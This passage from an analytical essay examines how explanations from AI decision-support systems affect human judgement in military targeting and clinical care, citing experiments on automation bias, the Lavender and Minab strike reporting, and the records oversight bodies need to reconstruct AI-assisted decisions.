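Advice can also fail to influence people. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in charge of a simulated remote gun, with the task of protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared with either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone. Trainees could shoot by clicking the mouse, but the rules allowed this only after they had positively identified hostile intent.

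Some clips had boxes and labels naming the objects on the screen, like those of image-recognition software. The labels were correct in some of these clips and wrong in others. Neither their presence nor their accuracy had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision.

Trainees' decisions left plenty of room for the labels to help. For one series of clips at the higher resolution, the paper's estimates imply that trainees decided correctly about nine times in ten when the stranger held a rifle, but less than a third of the time when the stranger held a camera. However, the study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Given the margin of error in that series, correct labels could have changed a 50% chance of a right decision to anywhere between about 40% and 60%.

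Dobos and colleagues offer two reasons trainees might have disregarded the labels. The briefing had warned that labels could be wrong, and people tend to trust what they can see for themselves. A label also gives little to reason with. A trainee who sees the word "rifle" beside a box can tell what the software detected, but not whether it responded to a barrel or to how the person was standing.

People behave differently when they can hardly see anything. In an experiment that Holbrook and colleagues published in 2024, described in the Houston Herald, participants saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each for 650 milliseconds and marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. After they made an identification, an AI-controlled robot agreed or disagreed in conversational language. Participants reversed their choice in most cases where the robot disagreed, although its disagreements were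 random. So people may disregard a system when they can see for themselves, but follow it when they cannot check it. An explanation would be most valuable in the second situation, but only if it gave the operator something to check.

### A dashboard and a chat window with the same evidence

Operators may soon ask a language model for an explanation and follow up with questions. Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues tested this in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), using software that detects cyber-attacks on drone networks. Their 57 participants had experience with AI, but the paper does not describe them as military. Each participant reviewed 20 alerts after the event and decided whether the software's verdict was sound. The software was right on 14 and wrong on six.

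A third of the participants saw only the verdict. Another third had a dashboard with SHAP values, counterfactuals, charts of how each input generally affected the model's output, and a tool for rerunning the model with different inputs. The rest could ask a language model about the same evidence in a chat window. The researchers had checked the SHAP values with a deletion test, so they had at least some connection to what the model used.

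| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Switched to the software's answer when it was right and they had been wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation made participants more accurate. But the software was right 70% of the time, so the chat group did hardly better than someone who accepted its every verdict would have. When the software was wrong, participants who had begun with the right answer usually abandoned it, and those with the chat window almost always did. Participants still rated chat slightly higher than the dashboard for usefulness and understanding.

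Nguyen and colleagues think fluent answers made the software's verdict easier to accept without checking the underlying data. This is plausible, since the two displays drew on the same evidence. They report statistical tests across all three groups but not between the two displays, so the difference between 29% and 11% is less certain than the difference between having explanations and having none. They recommend designs that require operators to verify something before accepting a verdict. For a drone alert, that might mean asking the operator to find the suspicious value in the network log before the chat window shows an interpretation.

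### Lavender's review times and the Vincennes

Experiments suggest that soldiers and cadets are cautious towards AI, but the best-known report from a real war suggests that officers used it hastily. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation of the AI system Lavender, based on interviews with intelligence officers. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person the system flagged, reportedly mainly to check that the person was male. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* summarises the investigation's findings: more than 30,000 targets were chosen with minimal human input, although officers knew that about 10% were false positives. If that means one flagged person in ten was not a militant, some 3,000 people were on the list by mistake.

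The Israel Defense Forces have denied using AI to identify militants and say that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also consider the account of reviews lasting seconds probably incorrect, citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

Those two accounts could both be partly true. When commanders accept a lower score, more names go on the list, including more mistaken ones, and the time officers spend on each name affects how many of those mistakes they catch. The dispute also shows why explaining an individual score may not be enough. An officer told that a phone pattern and a change of address gave someone a score of 80% would still need to know why 80% was high enough, and how often people with that score turned out to be civilians.

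Commanders may not have known when they were looking at a machine's work. NZ Herald reports that intelligence given to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate whether it came from human analysts or software. Participants in *Black Box Warfare* could be warier of AI because the researchers told them the source, but a commander who receives an unlabelled list cannot make that distinction.

The opposite error, rejecting a correct output, can also kill. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead.

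The US Navy's investigation found that data recorded by the *Vincennes* showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The investigators thought that stress and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part. On that account, the crew expected an attack and misread the evidence, rather than weighing a recommendation and overruling it. In the Israeli experiment, more source data reportedly closed the gap between AI and human advice, but on the *Vincennes* the correct data was already available and did not prevent the mistake.

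### Work at speed and in volume

A survey participant judges a few scenarios with nothing at stake, while an officer may have to judge hundreds during a war. Georgia Tech (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report that US forces, using Maven and Anthropic's Claude, struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. A military that wanted to check each decision would have to review that many. The average does not show how long anyone spent on a decision, because many teams work at once and planners may have prepared some targets beforehand.

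Reviewing 30,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 167 hours. At ten minutes each, enough to read an explanation and compare it with other intelligence, the review would take 5,000 hours. Fifty officers working ten hours a day could finish in ten days, but an army that adopted the software to save staff may not have 50 officers to spare.

Errors are also much more frequent in experiments than they are likely to be in a system that a military chooses to keep. The advice was wrong about half the time at West Point and 30% of the time in the drone study, so participants had regular reminders to be careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer whose system is right 98 times in 100 might see no mistake all morning and stop reading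 the explanations by the afternoon, which a study that ends after ten or 20 decisions would not detect.

To measure how explanations affect officers' ability to catch errors over a full shift, researchers could have them review several hundred nominations, including a few planted errors. One group would see reasons that tests had shown to be faithful, another would see merely plausible reasons, and a third would see none. The researchers could then compare how many errors each group caught in the first and last hours. The studies described here did not include such an experiment, partly because it would take a great deal of officers' time.

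Time pressure can also narrow an officer's options before the officer sees them. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines aircraft with only minutes of fuel left and an AI that highlights a single building. An explanation of that choice would not reveal the buildings the software had passed over, and the officer would have no time to ask about them.

Shereshevsky raises a different concern about volume, which applies even if every recommendation is correct. People working by hand might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system might find 50 in a day. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they lacked the capacity to strike more. An explanation attached to each target could help an officer confirm that it is lawful, and so make all 50 easier to approve, but it would not prompt anyone to ask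 whether 50 strikes a day are too many.

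## What oversight bodies need to reconstruct a decision

An officer who approves dozens of strikes a day is unlikely to remember months later what was on the screen for one of them. An investigator has to establish what the system received, what it produced, and what the officer saw and did. Witnesses can be badly wrong about all of this. On the *Vincennes*, the ship's recorded data exposed the crew's mistake about Flight 655.

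The explanation on the officer's screen covers a small part of what an investigator needs. It might give radio traffic as the main reason for flagging a house, but not how old the intercepts were, which other houses scored nearly as high, or whether the officer read the explanation. It may also misrepresent how the system reached its recommendation, and an investigator cannot check this without other records.

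Records updated after the event can also mislead investigators. The simplified sepsis alert sounds when the model's risk score is above 0.5. At 2 a.m. a patient has high lactate and a fast heart rate, but nobody has ordered an antibiotic, so the score is 0.4 and the alert does not sound. A doctor orders the antibiotic at 5 a.m., and the patient later dies. If an investigator reruns the model on the final patient record, the score is 0.8, and it looks as if staff ignored an alert for three hours. To avoid blaming them wrongly, the hospital needs the values the model had at 2 a.m., including the absence of an order.

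### What to record

| Item | What to keep | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Each value as the model received it, its source and age, and any gaps | Rerun the model |
| Model | The exact version, its settings and thresholds, and the code that prepares its inputs | Rerun the model |
| Options | Every option scored, and every option excluded, with the rule that excluded it | Rerun the ranking and look for wrongly excluded options |
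| Display | The recommendation, explanation and warnings as they appeared | Establish what the operator could have known |
| Time | When the screen opened and closed, and which details the operator opened | Identify reviews too short to be careful |
| Action | Whether the operator accepted, changed or rejected the recommendation, and why | Assess the decision |

The inputs, model and options let someone reproduce the output. The other three items only document what happened, but rerunning the software cannot replace them.

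To reproduce a recommendation, an oversight body needs access to the model version that produced it, and a record of the version number won't help if the supplier has deleted that version. Hospitals and armies that rent a language model over the internet are especially likely to lose access. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic removed access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all users, after the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. While the models were unavailable, a customer who had to explain a recommendation from one of them could not have rerun it.

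For a language model, the inputs include the user's question, the developer's hidden instructions and any documents the software retrieved. Even with all of these, the model may not give the same answer twice, as Bolla and colleagues found. Turning off the random choice of words helps, but small rounding differences on a busy server can still change the answer. An investigator could run the model 20 times and find that it recommends the same drug in 17 runs. That would show the recommendation was typical, but the investigator would still need a saved copy of the original answer to establish what the doctor read.

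Reproducing the output is still worthwhile because it lets investigators ask questions that the explanation's designers never considered. Investigators can remove the antibiotic order from the sepsis model's inputs, or replace a week-old intercept with a current one, and see whether the recommendation changes. They cannot run these tests with only a saved explanation.

### Why a later explanation may differ

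A supplier asked to account for an old recommendation may offer to regenerate the explanation. If an update has since changed SHAP's baseline from someone with no risk factors to someone already on an antibiotic, the antibiotic order disappears from the sepsis chart, even though the model and the patient's risk are unchanged. An investigator who saw only the new chart would not know that the doctor's chart had included the antibiotic order, which was a clue to the model's weakness.

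The LIME chart can also change when LIME is rerun with a new random sample, unless the developer saved the random seed. If someone asks a language model to explain its recommendation a month later, it generates a new justification.

Investigators need the original display to decide whether the operator acted reasonably, and fresh tests of the preserved model to find out why it made the recommendation. They should answer these questions separately. A month of testing might reveal that the model relied on a ward code, but it would be unfair to blame a doctor for missing something the screen never showed.

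### Logs and incident reports in health law

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera. Those logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

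A provider of clinical software could probably comply with the European rule by logging inputs, outputs and errors, without recording the explanation shown on the screen or the doctor's response. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, so a hospital might have deleted them by the time a family first complains a year after a death. The rule is a useful minimum, but a hospital that wants to reconstruct individual decisions will have to specify what else to record and how long to keep it.

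In the United States, much of what outsiders can learn about a medical device comes from public summaries and reports of harm. FDA's summary of a cleared device typically covers its intended use, its similarity to a product already on the market and the testing behind the clearance. This can help a hospital choose software, but it describes the product as FDA cleared it. An investigator needs to know which version and settings were running when the patient was treated.

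Manufacturers must report to FDA when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. Hospitals also have reporting duties, while individual doctors generally report voluntarily. These reports depend on someone suspecting the software. When the software fails to raise an alert, or a doctor follows a plausible but wrong suggestion, staff may record the case as a missed diagnosis. Outside researchers had to show how many patients Epic's sepsis model missed. Software that qualifies for the decision support exemption is not a device, so these duties don't cover it.

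### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The fullest account of how this happened is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry and is not an official finding. The Pentagon has not released the inquiry's report.

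The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and that it had a football pitch and play markings by 2018. According to the officials, an analyst noticed changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day.

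The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* also cites a *New York Times* finding that targeting officials used satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, because a picture from 2019 should have shown a playground. The image may have been older than reported, or the officials may have missed what was in it. An oversight body could determine which from the target file, with the image and its date.

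There is strong evidence that the United States carried out the strike. Republic World's *Minab Bloodshed* (2026) reported in early March that US military investigators thought American forces were likely responsible. According to Kurdistan24's *In the Rubble of an Iranian School, a Father's Grief* (2026), Reuters and the research group Bellingcat identified the weapons as Tomahawks, a type of American cruise missile. But the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in July that he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what happened. Accounts also differ on whether two or three missiles hit the school.

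The death toll is disputed too. Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, reports that Minab's prosecutor announced 156 deaths in April, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, puts the toll at 168 civilians. Some news reports say Iranian state media counted 168 dead children, perhaps because someone mistook the total for the number of children.

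In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

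### What is known about AI's role

No official body has published a finding that AI caused the strike. Bloomberg's sources listed over-reliance on AI as one of several contributing failures, alongside outdated intelligence, a rushed schedule and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. They said some people at US Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Just Security cites later reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence.

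These accounts could all be true. Maven may have worked as designed while its users assumed it performed a check that it didn't. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Palantir has since added a function that reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This suggests the software previously lacked such a function or had a weaker one, but it doesn't show that the new function would have caught the error at Minab.

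A better explanation of the model might not have helped either. Suppose the screen had given the reason "listed in the intelligence database as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility". That could have been a faithful account of why the software recommended the site, and most officers would have found it plausible, but it would still have been wrong about the building. The officer needed to know when somebody had last confirmed the listing and whether any other system held information that contradicted it.

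### What Congress asked, and what would answer it

In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth what role AI had, if any, in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations during the campaign (Common Dreams, *Question for Hegseth*, 2026). Hegseth later told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions". *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas) quotes him and Gary Corn, a former Pentagon lawyer, who said investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. Hegseth's answer does not explain what role AI had or whether it was reasonable to rely on it. The following records would help establish both.

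| Question about Minab | Record that would help answer it |
|---|---|
| Did Maven rank the site, or only display a target that people had chosen? | The software's output, with its version, settings and list of options |
| Did a language model summarise the intelligence? | The prompt, the source documents and the text it wrote |
| Could Maven have found the analyst's note from 2019? | A list of the databases connected to it when staff prepared the target |
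| Could officers see how old the listing and the image were? | A copy of the screen |
| Did anyone dismiss a warning? | The warning, the time, and the name and reason of the person who dismissed it |
| Who checked for civilians? | The checks required, completed and skipped |

A record that lists only "Maven" would not show which language model had handled the intelligence on a particular site. Just Security reports that, in a sworn statement from June 2026, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said a version of xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven's workflows during the war. Other reports describe the use of Claude.

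The last row matters because logs usually don't record the steps people left out. Central Command had cut its civilian-harm team from 10 people to one, and the officials said that nobody from such a team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory. A software log would show that the review was missing only if the system had a field for it and someone had left that field blank.

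Lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings on the Iran school strike in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). More than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth again on 8 October. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had by then been all but complete for months, but Hegseth's advisers intended to hold it until after the elections, according to sources cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon seems not to have released it by early December. The House defence bill would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the report to send it to the Armed Services Committee. This may achieve little, because the Pentagon can delay the deadline by saying that the investigation is still under way. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and have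 signalled that they will investigate the war, according to International Business Times UK's *Pete Hegseth Faces Questions Over Kuwait Strike That Killed Six US Troops*.

### New rules on military records

Congress is also considering rules for future decisions. According to Just Security, Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require the military to keep records of targeting decisions, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would require documentation and audit mechanisms for high-consequence uses of AI. The Senate's defence bill would create a repository of AI failures. A clause in the House bill would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about using force, and require that AI to be auditable and traceable. The directive would then cover software like Maven much more clearly than its current text does.

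Just Security criticises the senators' bills for giving little guidance on what the military must keep to reconstruct a decision. It also says that most of them focus on technical failures, and few require reports of civilian harm or over-reliance. The Minab case shows why this gap is serious. If officers wrongly assumed that Maven checked for outdated intelligence, the software had not malfunctioned, and a repository of malfunctions might contain nothing about their mistake.

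In older investigations, reviewers could often work out the human reasoning behind a mistake. A commentary in War on the Rocks cites the review of a US drone strike that killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Reviewers reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. The commentary warns that the military could not learn in this way from an AI system if nobody can follow how it arrived at a target. That is right about opaque models, although a preserved model can at least be tested. Reviewers also need to know what a strike did. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the British Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without those records, it would be hard to tell which decisions to investigate.

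### Secrecy, privacy and trade secrets

Military records can reveal sources, methods and the limits of a sensor, so there is good reason to restrict who reads them. They should still be kept, since inspectors and congressional committees can review classified material. The military can also release records in part. The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) describes a US Army report of nearly 400 pages on an attack that killed six American soldiers. The Army gave the report to the soldiers' families with more than 50 pages completely blank. A redacted report can still establish a sequence of events, though readers cannot tell whether pages were withheld to protect a source or to avoid embarrassment.

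If a hospital copied a patient's full record every time software made a recommendation, the record could leak from more places. The hospital could instead store a link to the exact version of each value the software used, provided that its record system keeps old versions. It can also allow access only to investigators and set a deletion date. That date should allow for how long patients have to complain or sue, which is often much longer than six months.

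Software suppliers may refuse to hand over a model because a competitor could copy it, but an oversight body doesn't necessarily need its own copy. The contract could require the supplier to preserve each version and let inspectors run tests on the supplier's computers, or to deposit a copy with an independent third party. Depositing a copy is safer if the supplier goes bankrupt or has a reason to get rid of the evidence. In disputes over credit scores, the EU Court of Justice similarly allows a regulator or court to examine material that a company claims is secret.

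### When a log passes for judgement

A detailed log can make a careless decision look well supervised. Suppose an officer approves 60 targets in half an hour and selects "verified" for each one. The military could produce 60 complete records, each with a name, a time and a human approval, even though the officer spent an average of 30 seconds on each target. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-supported decisions.

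Requiring a written reason helps only if the form asks a specific question. People asked for "justification" will soon paste in the same sentence every time. The form could instead ask which independent source confirms the building's current use, and when someone last checked it. For the Minab school, an accurate answer would have required a recent image or a report from someone who knew the site. An investigator could also check this kind of answer later, unlike an entry that reads only "verified".

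Viewing times need similar care. Five seconds on a complicated target is good evidence that the officer did not read the explanation, but a longer time does not show that the officer did, because the screen may have stayed open during a phone call. If supervisors punish short reviews, staff will learn to leave the screen open. Oversight bodies can learn more from a whole shift by checking how often the officer rejected or changed a recommendation, which outside sources the officer opened, and whether the officer caught errors that testers had planted.
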